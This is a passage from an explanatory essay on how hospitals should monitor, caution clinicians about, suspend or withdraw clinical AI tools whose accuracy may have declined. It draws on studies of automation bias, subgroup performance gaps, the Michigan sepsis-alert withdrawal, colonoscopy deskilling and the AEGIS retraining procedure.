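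This shows that doctors can make use of a warning, but the effect may have come entirely from the traffic light, which marked the particular recommendations to doubt. The cardiology team can only say that more of the tool's suggestions than usual may be wrong.

Vaguer preparation has worked less well. NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received flawed ChatGPT suggestions still did significantly worse than those who received sound ones. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, the type of introductory tutorial radiologists received did not significantly affect how they assessed lung nodules. That study covered only 140 assessments, so it could have missed a modest effect.

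Drug-safety letters offer a much longer record from real practice. *How direct healthcare professional communications are operationalised*, an Irish study, defines them as messages in which a manufacturer or regulator tells health professionals to take certain actions or adapt their practice. According to *Impact of safety warnings for fluoroquinolones on prescribing behaviour*, many studies in three systematic reviews of such warnings contradict one another. *Information from Pharmaceutical Companies*, another review, includes a study that found no change in prescribing after letters about side effects. In a second study, mailed warnings and visits from sales representatives did not speed up a fall in prescribing that had already begun. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* found that practices differed in how they responded to the same letter about a bladder drug.

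An email notice could therefore have little effect, or affect only some of the cardiologists. The Irish study suggests putting alerts in the patient's electronic record, where the prescriber decides, and making clear who is responsible for acting on them. By the same reasoning, the cardiology notice should appear beside the tool's suggestion.

### What a notice costs

If cardiologists see 500 patients a month and spend 30 seconds on an extra check for each, the notice takes up about four hours of their time a month. The loss would be much greater if the notice led them to stop using a sound tool.

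Early warnings about varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, may have had that effect. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* reports that varenicline use fell by 38.0% in Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes, after early FDA communications and a change to the label. The study was observational, so it can't show how much of the fall the warnings caused. The researchers say the decline may have harmed public health, presumably because fewer smokers quit. The FDA removed its strongest warning about the drug in 2016, after a large trial found no significant increase in psychiatric harm.

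People can be especially unforgiving of algorithms. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, and paid them for accuracy. People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, chose it less often than people who hadn't, even if they had also seen it beat the human. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites work by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people penalized machines more heavily than human experts for the same error rate.

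Whether abandoning the tool would harm patients depends on how much it normally helps. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If the cardiology tool had the same effects, it would add about 12 points to cardiologists' accuracy when it was right 90% of the time, and would still add 10 when it was right 84% of the time:

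0.84 × 13.4 − 0.16 × 4.8 = 10.5

Cardiologists who stopped using the model would lose ten points of accuracy to avoid a decline that had lowered it by about one. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, the sound model helped much less and the biased one did much more harm, so clinicians would have done better to ignore the biased one.

Vicente and Matute saw no sign that participants overreacted to warnings. In their first experiment, participants did about equally well with and without a warning on images where the AI was right. However, those images were easy, and the experiments lasted minutes. The third premise holds only if cardiologists keep using the tool for what it still does well, so the notice has to explain how to do that.

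### Writing the notice

Suppose that in 11 of March's 16 errors, the patient had heart disease and the tool suggested another cause, such as acid reflux. Normally about half of its errors are of this kind. Chance alone would produce 11 or more out of 16 about one time in ten, so the pattern may mean nothing. But a missed heart attack can kill, so the team should mention it. The notice might read:

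> **Diagnostic support tool: caution for cardiology, 14 April to 15 May**
>
> In our March audit, 16 of the tool's 100 suggestions in cardiology were wrong, compared with the usual 10 or so. In 11 of the 16, the patient had heart disease and the tool suggested a cause outside the heart. We rechecked the 16 cases and found no fault in the audit, but we don't know whether the tool has got worse. A month like this can happen by chance, and most cautions like this will probably end with the tool found sound. This caution covers all cardiology patients. We have seen no change in the other three specialties. Until 15 May, please write down your own most likely diagnosis before you open the tool's suggestion. Never rule out heart disease because the tool suggests another cause. Order the tests you would have ordered without the tool. Otherwise, keep using it as usual. By 15 May we will tell you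 whether this caution has ended, continues or has led to a suspension. If you see a suggestion you think is wrong, call the AI monitoring team on extension 4410.

The instruction to write a diagnosis before seeing the AI's recommendation comes from research on the order in which people see advice. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a researcher reports that physicians deferred more to an AI if they saw its recommendation first. A mammography study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* supports the warning about ruling out disease. Radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, and eye tracking showed that they spent less time looking at those cases.

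If the tool displays reasons or references, the notice should add that these don't make a suggestion correct. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of 46 physicians, advice from a language model raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the physicians resisted 92% of wrong recommendations without a supporting citation and only 35% of those with one.

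A hospital might be tempted to send something shorter:

> Clinicians are reminded that AI tools can make mistakes. Please use clinical judgement when reviewing the diagnostic support tool's suggestions.

This was equally true in February and April, so a cardiologist who reads the message learns nothing about March and has no particular reason to do anything differently. Vicente and Matute's second experiment is some evidence for such messages, because a general warning did reduce errors. But the participants read it just before a short task, and a message that never changes may have less effect on someone who has seen it every day for a year.

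Any notice can also distort the next audit, because cardiologists may copy fewer of the tool's wrong answers into the record or open the tool only for difficult patients. April's audit therefore needs the same blinded review and case-mix adjustment as March's. The diagnoses that cardiologists write down before seeing the tool's answer also show how accurate they would be if the hospital switched the tool off.

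### False alarms and expiry dates

Clinicians may stop reading notices if the hospital sends them early. If the chance of a lasting decline is 22% each time, nearly four in five notices will prove unfounded. With four sound specialties, the hospital would send about two unnecessary notices a year, so each specialty would get one roughly every two years, which seems tolerable. But an emergency doctor who used ten such tools would get about five a year.

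A hospital with many tools should therefore require stronger evidence before sending a notice about one whose errors do little harm. It should send each notice only to the people who use the tool in the affected specialty, and tell them how the investigation ended. Nobody has tested whether these steps keep clinicians reading the notices, but the team should lose less credibility over a false alarm if it said in the notice that this was possible.

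People are reluctant to declare a tool safe, so a temporary notice with no expiry date can become permanent and end up ignored. An automatic expiry date prevents this, but it could also end a notice during a real decline because the person in charge was away. On the review date, a named person should have to end the notice, renew it with the latest evidence or recommend suspending the tool.

The CUSUM from the March audit can help decide whether to keep the notice. The notice can end if April has the usual ten errors, but it should continue if April has another 16.

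With 12 errors in April, the chart would be at 1.52, just below the 1.6 that triggers a notice. The team might end the notice then and have to send another in May if 15 errors raised the chart to 2.75. To avoid switching back and forth, it could keep each notice in place until the chart drops below 1. At that level, a team that started with a 2.2% probability of a decline would put it at about 6%. After two renewals, the team should pay for a larger audit instead of renewing the notice a third time.

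### Patients and liability

Patients have a reasonable claim to know about a caution because their diagnosis may be wrong. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* cites studies showing that patients want to know when clinicians use AI, but reports that there is no template yet for telling them. The case against telling every patient is that most cautions will prove unfounded, a patient can do little with the information, and some might refuse sound advice because of it.

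A reasonable compromise is for clinicians to answer honestly if patients ask, and to explain the caution if it changes their care, for example by adding a blood test. The hospital should also keep a list of the patients for whom cardiologists have used the tool since the start of March. If the decline proves real, the hospital can review those patients' diagnoses and contact anyone a wrong suggestion may have harmed.

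Keeping quiet about a suspected fault would leave both doctors and patients worse off, and it could also look very bad for the hospital later. Clinicians may still suspect that a notice is there to protect the hospital. If a cardiologist receives one and then follows a wrong suggestion from the AI, the patient's lawyer can ask why the cardiologist ignored the warning. The notice could well count against the cardiologist, though the law differs between countries. But the cardiologist was already responsible for the diagnosis before receiving the notice.

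In the Radiological Society of North America press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests that users who feel accountable for their own decisions are less prone to automation bias.

The objection is much stronger when a notice requires something clinicians can't do. Telling them to "verify every output" makes them responsible for all the tool's errors without giving them the time or means to find them. In a fair notice, the hospital asks for a few specific actions and states what it will do in return, such as finishing its investigation by a certain date. Even a good notice has limits. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who had a warning still made more mistakes than those who had no AI. If patient safety depends on cardiologists catching nearly every error, the hospital should switch the tool off in cardiology.

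## Declines confined to one specialty

The April caution goes only to cardiologists, because the tool still met its benchmark in the other three specialties. A hospital that tracked only an overall figure would have had little reason to send the caution.

### How an average hides a local fall

March's overall accuracy of 88.5% is only one standard error below the benchmark, and an unchanged tool would do at least this badly in about 18% of months. Cardiology accounts for a quarter of the cases, so a six-point fall there lowers overall accuracy by only 1.5 points.

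If the fall lasts, it will take a long time to detect from the overall figure. The team would need about 2,600 cases, or six and a half months of audits in all four specialties, for an 80% chance of detecting the overall drop of 1.5 points. It would need only about 180 cardiology cases for the same chance of detecting the six-point drop there. If accuracy in the other three specialties rose to 92%, the overall figure would be 90% and would not show the fall in cardiology.

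In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a readmission model at an academic hospital and tested it at a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. Accuracy was 6.1 points lower on average at the second hospital, but 15.4 points lower in a group that made up 41.8% of its patients. If that group was about as large at the first hospital, accuracy for everyone else hardly changed.

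### The more groups, the more false alarms

Checking each specialty separately can reveal such a decline, but it adds false alarms, just as checking more months does. A hospital that runs ten such tools in four specialties gets 40 figures a month, and at least one will usually be as bad as cardiology's March figure even if nothing has changed.

Dolin and colleagues suggest searching for the group with the largest fall, subject to a minimum group size. This is riskier still, because the worst group can score low by chance. If a team splits its patients into 20 groups of 50, and true accuracy is 90% in all of them, the worst group will typically score about 82%. Singh and colleagues therefore use one part of the data to find a suspicious group and another to test it. This takes a lot of data. In one simulation with 8,000 cases from each setting, their method detected only 56% of declines confined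 to one group.

The Bonferroni correction guards against even a single false alarm, so it misses many real declines. A team that can live with a few false alarms can instead control the false discovery rate, which is the average share of its alarms that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each of m groups, the team calculates a p-value, the chance that an unchanged tool would do at least this badly, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It then finds the largest k for which

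p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) × q,

where q is the false discovery rate it will accept, and flags the k groups with the smallest p-values. Suppose q is 10%, and these are the six smallest of the hospital's 40 p-values, with the rest all above 0.10:

| Rank k | p-value | Limit (k/40 × 0.10) | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.0075 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.010 | Yes |
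| 5 | 0.03 | 0.0125 | No |
| 6 (cardiology in March) | 0.04 | 0.015 | No |

A Bonferroni correction at the same 10% would flag only the first two. Neither method flags cardiology, but that doesn't make the April notice a mistake. A 10% false discovery rate means that about nine in ten alarms are right, which is a sensible standard for a suspension but much stricter than a low-stakes notice needs.

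For monitors that run continuously, Dolin and colleagues point to methods such as e-BH, which replaces p-values with running likelihood ratios. To flag one group out of four at a 10% rate, e-BH requires a ratio of at least 4/0.10, or 40. If the team starts all four counts on a planned date and cardiology then has 16 errors every month, cardiology's ratio is 29 after two months and 157 after three. With 40 monitors, the threshold rises to 400, which cardiology's ratio would pass after a fourth month.

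A group with no alarm may have too few patients for a test to detect a decline. In the synthetic data of *KAISEN*, error rates differed between age groups by 11 percentage points on average, yet the difference was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. The smallest age group had about 30 ill patients, too few for the test to reliably detect a gap of less than 33 percentage points.

### Estimating accuracy in cardiology

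The team also wants to know how accurate the tool now is in cardiology. The raw 84% is noisy, and the overall 88.5% mostly describes other specialties. Partial pooling, also called shrinkage, gives an estimate between a specialty's own figure and the usual average:

estimate = average + w × (observed − average)

w = b²/(b² + s²)

Here b is the standard deviation of true accuracy across specialties, and s is the standard error of the observed figure. If b is 2 points and s is 3, then w is 4/13, and the best estimate of cardiology's accuracy after March is 90 − (4/13 × 6), or about 88.2%. After three months at 84%, s² drops from 9 to 3, w rises to 4/7, and the estimate falls to about 86.6%. If 87% is the lowest accuracy cardiologists can tolerate, the probability that true accuracy is below that level is about 24% after one month at 84% and 63% after three.

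The team can estimate b from old audits. If the specialties' monthly figures have a variance of 13 and sampling error accounts for 9 of that, the remaining 4 is b², so b is 2 points. This estimate is rough because it comes from only four specialties. The estimate for cardiology after March would be 89.4% if b were 1 point and 86.2% if it were 4 points.

Pooling also assumes that differences between specialties follow a bell curve, which isn't true when a data feed breaks. If the tool scored 70% in cardiology one month, the formula would give an estimate of about 84%, even though a score of 70% would almost never occur by chance. Partial pooling is useful for judging moderate falls, but a team shouldn't use it to overrule an alarm.

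*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) looks for groups of patients about whom equally accurate models disagree. For a high-priority group, it recommends that a hospital collect more data, apply shrinkage in the meantime, or restrict the model's use. The vulnerability score ranged from 0.032 to 0.394 across 145 hospitals, so the paper advises each hospital to run its own audit.

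### Gaps that were there from the start

Models often do much better in one part of a hospital than in another. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports an AUC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested language models on the records of 39,375 patients. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 4, had an F1 score (an average of sensitivity and positive predictive value that is low when either is low) of 0.87 for ophthalmology, 0.74 for cardiology and 0.02 for orthopaedics. The very low orthopaedics score may be partly due to how the hospital defined its categories.

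A model's performance can also differ between sites. In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025), a model's sensitivity was about 14% higher at one site than at another, although the site with lower sensitivity had supplied more of the training data.

Accuracy can hide a model's weakness in one specialty even when the team calculates it for that specialty alone. *Evaluating an AI Decision Support System for the Emergency Department* tested a model that predicts which patients need admission. Its accuracy was 77% in obstetrics and gynaecology and 75% in urology, but it missed 57% of the obstetric and gynaecological patients who needed admission (164 of 290), compared with 26% in urology.

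These are mostly differences between groups over the same period, not declines. The AUC of 0.76 in intensive care may not have fallen at all. Each specialty therefore needs a benchmark based on its own past performance. A common AUC benchmark of 0.82 would trigger constant alarms in intensive care and miss a fall from 0.90 to 0.83 in the emergency department.

Specialty may also be the wrong way to divide patients. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), an automated search found groups with larger performance gaps than the usual divisions by sex or age showed. Some of these groups matched no recorded characteristic. The paper suggests that an expert look for something those cases have in common, and that specialists review similar patients in the meantime.

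### When to switch the tool off in one specialty

None of these studies describes a hospital that suspended a model in one specialty and kept it running in the others. The nearest real example comes from Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*. University of Cambridge researchers built a breast cancer prognosis model from the records of almost a million women and released it for women only. That was a limit set at launch, not a response to a decline, so the case for specialty-specific suspension rests on reasoning. It seems sound if four conditions hold:

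1. The fall is real in that specialty. For cardiology, the team has ruled out a measurement fault and the probability of a lasting decline is above the 63% at which suspension becomes the best response.
2. The cause is local, such as new software on the heart-tracing machines.
3. The software can enforce the boundary. If the hospital only asks cardiologists to ignore the tool, they will still see its suggestions.
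4. The specialty can work safely without the tool.

One month of good figures elsewhere is weak evidence for the second condition, so the team needs evidence about the cause itself.

The fourth condition is easy to get wrong because a tool can be worse than it was and still be better than the alternative. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* makes this argument about a sepsis model called BIAlert. In intensive care, where few variables were informative, the model's AUC was 0.857, while two standard bedside scores had AUCs of 0.459, slightly worse than guessing. Restricting the model to the emergency department would have excluded the 46% of the hospital's sepsis activations that arose elsewhere, including those of the patients most likely to die. Among patients with sepsis activations, 24.8% of those in intensive care died,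 compared with 10.4% of those in the emergency department.

The cardiology team can check this condition by comparing the diagnoses cardiologists already record before opening the tool with their final ones. If the first diagnoses are right in 82 of 100 cases and the final ones in 87, the tool is still helping, and suspending it would mean about five fewer correct diagnoses per hundred patients. If the figures are 86 and 83, cardiologists diagnose more accurately without it.

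### Boundaries that don't fit the problem

Some patients are under the care of two specialties. Suppose one of the other three specialties is kidney medicine, and a patient with failing kidneys and chest pain is under both teams. If the software hides suggestions according to the doctor's department, the kidney specialist will see the suspect suggestion and may well repeat it to the cardiologist. It is safer to hide it for any patient with an open cardiology referral. If 40 of the kidney team's 500 monthly patients are also under cardiology, that team loses the tool for 8% of its patients, which seems acceptable. The audit needs a corresponding rule, fixed in advance, for deciding which specialty's count includes these patients.

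A fault shared across specialties is more dangerous because suspending the tool in cardiology can seem to solve the problem. Suppose the mismatched troponin units come from a laboratory feed that serves the whole hospital. Ten in every 100 cardiology patients have an affected result, and the tool makes six extra errors among those ten. In each of the other three specialties, only two in 100 patients are affected, which adds about one error per specialty to the monthly audit, too few to notice. If every specialty sees 500 patients a month, the fault causes about 30 extra wrong suggestions in cardiology and 18 in the other three combined, and those 18 would continue if the tool were suspended only in cardiology.

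The team can find out quickly by sorting cases by laboratory result instead of by specialty. Among 50 affected patients from the other three specialties, a sound tool would make about five errors, and a tool with the faulty feed would make about 35. The hospital should then hide the tool's suggestions for every patient with an affected result until someone corrects the units, or withdraw the tool everywhere if the software can't do that. Singh and colleagues traced part of their readmission model's decline to a similar fault. The two hospitals had extracted the number of emergency visits differently, and once the researchers corrected this, changes in the patients' data no longer caused a significant fall in any group.

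The hardest case is a decline confined to one ethnic group. Suppose 20 of March's 100 cardiology patients belong to an ethnic minority, and the tool was wrong for eight of them and for eight of the other 80. If ethnicity made no difference, the chance of a split this uneven would be about 0.3%. If the team had tried ten ways of dividing the patients, the chance of finding at least one such split would be about 3%. If new cases confirm the gap, the hospital has to decide whether to switch the tool off for that group.

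Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that it can be right to offer a tool only to the groups it serves well, if using it on the others would harm them. They consider a skin-disease model from Google whose 16,530 training images included 46 of the darkest skin type. If such a tool did dark-skinned patients more good than harm, they would offer it to everyone and state its accuracy for each group. If it did more harm than good, they would withhold it from those patients, tell them why, give them easier access to doctors and urgently collect the missing data. They argue that withholding it from everyone would leave light-skinned patients worse off without helping anyone.

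*Generalization* warns that exclusion of this kind can repeat past discrimination, especially when the dividing line is social rather than biological. Vandersluis and Savulescu concede that selective release could weaken a company's incentive to serve minorities at all, and that protected characteristics may raise legal problems. They limit their argument to conditions that are rare in the excluded group, and say that common ones such as heart disease need separate study. That limit matters for cardiology, which sees patients from the minority every month. The hospital therefore can't claim that the data don't exist, and any exclusion should be short.

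The team should first find out why the tool fails for these patients, because the cause may be something associated with ethnicity rather than ethnicity itself. *KAISEN* cites a 2020 study in which fingertip oxygen sensors missed dangerously low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. If an inaccurate reading like that is causing the tool's errors, the hospital can hide every suggestion that relies on it, for all patients. This also avoids depending on ethnicity records, which may be missing or wrong. If the team finds no such cause and the tool is harming the group, it is defensible to stop using the tool for them for a short time and have a senior cardiologist review their cases instead. I would not exclude a group that the tool still helps, even if it helps others more.

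### Changing the threshold instead

In *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening*, Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025) reply to Vandersluis and Savulescu that a hospital can often keep the disadvantaged group in AI screening and change the threshold for that group. Their example is bowel screening in Sweden, where a stool test counts as positive at 40 micrograms of blood per gram for women and 80 for men, because the test tends to miss more cancers in women. Detection became more equal, but more women had colonoscopies that found nothing. They recommend the approach only where the test underdiagnoses a group, follow-up is low-risk and a clinician checks the positives.

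A specialty can use the same method if the model still ranks that specialty's patients well, as it did with the Scottish mammograms. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across institutions, so a threshold taken from another hospital could be badly wrong. Even with local thresholds set to 60% sensitivity, 13% of flags were correct at one site and 26% at another.

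In *KAISEN*'s simulations, using a separate threshold for each insurance group narrowed the gap in their error rates in all 48 runs, by 28.5 points on average. Recalibrating each group's predicted risks narrowed the gap in only 19 runs and widened it in 28. But a team can also narrow the gap by making the tool worse for the group it serves best. *KAISEN* limited this by requiring overall accuracy to stay at or above 96% of its original level.

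Retraining the model for everyone can also worsen its performance in groups where nothing was wrong. Singh and colleagues applied a Nebraska model of public insurance coverage to Louisiana. Retraining it on all the Louisiana data raised the overall AUC from 0.69 to 0.73, but the retrained model scored only 0.42 in one small group. An update aimed only at the affected group reached 0.75 overall and 0.66 in that small group. This comparison is biased toward the targeted update because the researchers picked the small group for the retrained model's poor performance there. The confidence intervals also overlap.

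The cardiology tool suggests a diagnosis and has no threshold to adjust, but the vendor could hide its least confident suggestions. If ten of March's 16 errors were among the 20 least confident of that month's 100 suggestions, the other 80 would be 92.5% accurate. If the pattern held in new cases, hiding those suggestions would be better for cardiologists than losing the tool.

Setting a new threshold takes far more data than deciding on a suspension. To measure sensitivity with a standard error of 4 percentage points, a team needs about 100 patients who have the condition. A specialty that audits ten such patients a month would need ten months. It can shorten the wait by pulling confirmed cases from its records, but it can only use cases from after the decline began.

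## Withdrawing a model and returning it to use

If the fault may extend beyond cardiology, the hospital may have to withdraw the tool, switching it off for all users until it meets stated conditions for return. Withdrawal disrupts more patients' care than any other response, so the team should write down in advance what would trigger it.

One reason to withdraw a tool is that it scores below the safety floor, the accuracy below which the hospital would rather have no tool. Suppose the hospital sets this floor, which is lower than the benchmark, at 80%. A tool with a true accuracy of 90%, checked on 100 cases a month, would score below 80% in fewer than one month in 1,000, so chance is a poor explanation for even one such month. If only one specialty is below the floor and the cause is local, suspending the tool there is enough. If the cause is unknown or could affect other specialties, the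 hospital should withdraw the tool everywhere.

A sustained decline across several specialties is another trigger for withdrawal. If all four specialties scored 84% in the same month, there would be 64 errors in the 400 audited cases. An unchanged tool would make that many errors in about one month in 8,000. But new audit software could also lower all four scores at once, so the team still has to check the measurement first.

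The hospital doesn't need statistics to justify withdrawing a tool when it finds a severe fault with a known cause. If an update sometimes makes the tool use the previous patient's blood results, one confirmed case is enough, because the fault could affect any patient and will continue until someone fixes it.

### A sepsis alert in Michigan

The best-known withdrawal of a clinical model fits none of these triggers neatly. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, to score each patient's risk of developing sepsis in the next six hours on a scale of 0 to 100. A score of 6 set off an alert for inpatients, according to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, an article from the university's own medical centre. The hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks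 after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) write in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis among patients, which led the model to give spurious alerts and the hospital's AI committee to stop using it. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the letter, chaired that committee.

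*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao, Singh and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts, using the model's scores from four health systems, including Michigan's. The study applied a threshold of 6 in all four systems and counted at most one alert per patient per day, so its totals may differ from the number of alerts nurses saw.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
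|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Three weeks into the pandemic, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts. The share of patients with an alert rose partly because the hospitals cancelled planned surgery, and patients waiting for planned operations are usually less ill. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the remaining 6,634 would still have produced 953 alerts a day, a share of 14%. The other 410 alerts a day came from patients who were more likely to trigger one than the patients of three weeks earlier.

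These patients may have been sicker, and if so, many of the extra alerts could have been correct. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy, so their count doesn't show that the alerts were false. They also note that hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections, so even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong treatment for a patient with COVID-19.

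The committee acted after nurses reported more alerts than they could handle. That was a good reason to act quickly, even without proof that the model had become less accurate, because alerts can't help patients if nobody has time to answer them. But a hospital in that position could estimate how often the alerts are correct in a day or two by having clinicians review 50 recent ones. If 10 were correct, the estimate would be 20%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish a model that is right half the time from one that is nearly always wrong.

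Finlayson and colleagues describe the model as deactivated and decommissioned, while Wong and colleagues write that the hospital paused the alerts. None of the three accounts gives the conditions for restarting the alerts or reports whether the hospital did so.

### What patients lose when a tool goes off

The case for withdrawing a faulty tool quickly is weaker if the tool was doing a lot of good. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that patients had a 19% lower risk of death where a hospital had introduced an alert system. If the alerts caused the whole difference, and 14% of patients would have died without them, switching them off would lead to about 27 more deaths per 1,000 patients. That estimate is probably far too high for Michigan, because the review covered many kinds of alert and hospitals that introduce one often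 improve their sepsis care in other ways at the same time. In a separate evaluation on Michigan patients from before the pandemic, several of the same researchers found that Epic's model had an AUC of only 0.63.

Colonoscopy offers more direct evidence, because researchers have compared the same procedure with and without AI. The software marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. The usual measure is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, that share was 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) cite a pooled gain of 8.1 percentage points from 20 randomized trials in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. A clinic that removed a working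 tool could expect to find adenomas in roughly 8 to 12 fewer patients per 100.

The loss from withdrawing a tool would be larger if doctors had come to rely on it. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them, at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off automatically according to the date. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors' detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

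If AI raises a doctor's performance 8 points above its original level, and relying on it lowers the doctor's unaided performance by 6, removing it would lower performance by 14 points instead of 8. But the Polish result may not be due to reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that comparing one three-month period with the next can't rule out seasonal variation, a longer trend or different patients. The number of advanced adenomas, those most likely to become cancer, was almost the same before and after, at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy.

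A newer study came closer to testing withdrawal. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
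|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before they had used it. The gain that the less experienced doctors seem to have kept is misleading, because three of the seven had low detection rates and did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The statistical model that accounted for differences between doctors showed almost no change.

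The Norwegian study doesn't refute the Polish one, because its confidence interval for experienced doctors still includes a fall of about 5 points. But it suggests that a loss of skill isn't inevitable, and that removing AI may do little harm where it wasn't helping. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it.

Before an emergency, a hospital can measure its dependence on a tool by copying the Polish on-and-off schedule. If it switched off the diagnostic tool one working day in five, about 20 of cardiology's 100 audited cases each month would show how cardiologists do without it. After a year, the team would have 240 such cases and could estimate cardiologists' unaided accuracy to within about 5 percentage points. Cardiologists would also keep practicing without the tool, and the hospital would test its fallback, such as having a second doctor review difficult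 cases. Patients seen on those days would lose the tool's help, so a hospital shouldn't do this with a tool known to save lives.

### When neither the current model nor its replacement is safe

Withdrawal is easier if a sound replacement is ready. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026, Karolinska Institutet, Sweden) proposes a procedure for models that a manufacturer retrains regularly. The procedure separates the decision about whether a newly trained model is fit for release from the decision about whether the model already in use is still safe.

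In each round, new labelled cases arrive. The manufacturer first tests the model in use on them, then adds them to the training data and trains a candidate to replace it. It tests the candidate on a fixed set of patients that never enters the training data, which the researchers call the golden dataset. In their demonstration with a sepsis model, they applied these rules to the candidate in order and stopped at the first that fit:

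1. Reject the candidate if its sensitivity is below 65%.
2. Send it for clinical review if its sensitivity is below 66%, its specificity is below 60%, or its sensitivity is more than 1.5 points below that of the first approved model.
3. Approve it on condition of closer monitoring if between 30% and 70% of the 34 monitored inputs have drifted, or if there are concerns about fairness or explainability.
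4. Otherwise, approve it.

A separate alarm covers the model in use. It sounds if that model's performance on the new cases is below the safety floor, or too far below its result on the golden dataset, or if more than 90% of the inputs have drifted. The candidate's result and the alarm can occur in any combination:

| | No alarm on the current model | Alarm on the current model |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate approved | Replace the current model as planned | Replace it urgently, if the candidate solves the problem |
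| Candidate rejected | Keep the current model | No safe model is available |

The last combination is why the two decisions should be separate. Evaluating only the candidate would mean rejecting it and leaving the failing model in use. Afdideh and colleagues call for escalation to regulators in this case, beyond an ordinary return to an earlier version. The natural response for a hospital is to withdraw the failing model.

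The researchers ran 11 rounds using public data on 20,336 intensive care patients from one hospital, 4,067 of whom formed the golden dataset. Rounds 0 to 5 used ordinary data. From round 6, they chose or altered the data to trigger each outcome.

| Round | New data | Candidate's sensitivity | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Patients from the same hospital | 72.3% to 75.3% | Approve | No |
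| 6 | Half the patients from a second hospital | 80.9% | Approve with monitoring | No |
| 7 | Patients from the first hospital | 70.2% | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 patients with grossly distorted inputs | 69.7% | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Patients from the first hospital | 82.4% | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 records with wrong labels and noisy inputs | 42.8% | Reject | Yes |

The researchers stress that their thresholds are illustrative and that a real product would need its own risk analysis. The results show that the procedure can reach every outcome, but also that its rules have gaps. The round 8 candidate was approved even though it was 2.6 points less sensitive than the first approved model. Rule 2 should have sent it for review, as it did in round 7 for a gap of 2.1 points, and the paper's main text doesn't explain the approval. Rule 3 applies only up to 70% drift, so a candidate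 can get full approval when nearly all the inputs have drifted but only conditional approval when half have.

The alarm in round 8 did not strengthen the case for releasing the approved candidate, although Afdideh and colleagues argue that alarms do. It sounded because the new inputs were distorted, and the candidate had passed only on the undistorted golden dataset. Nothing showed that the candidate would do better than the model in use on distorted inputs. The hospital would need to repair the data feed, and it might have to switch the model off until then.

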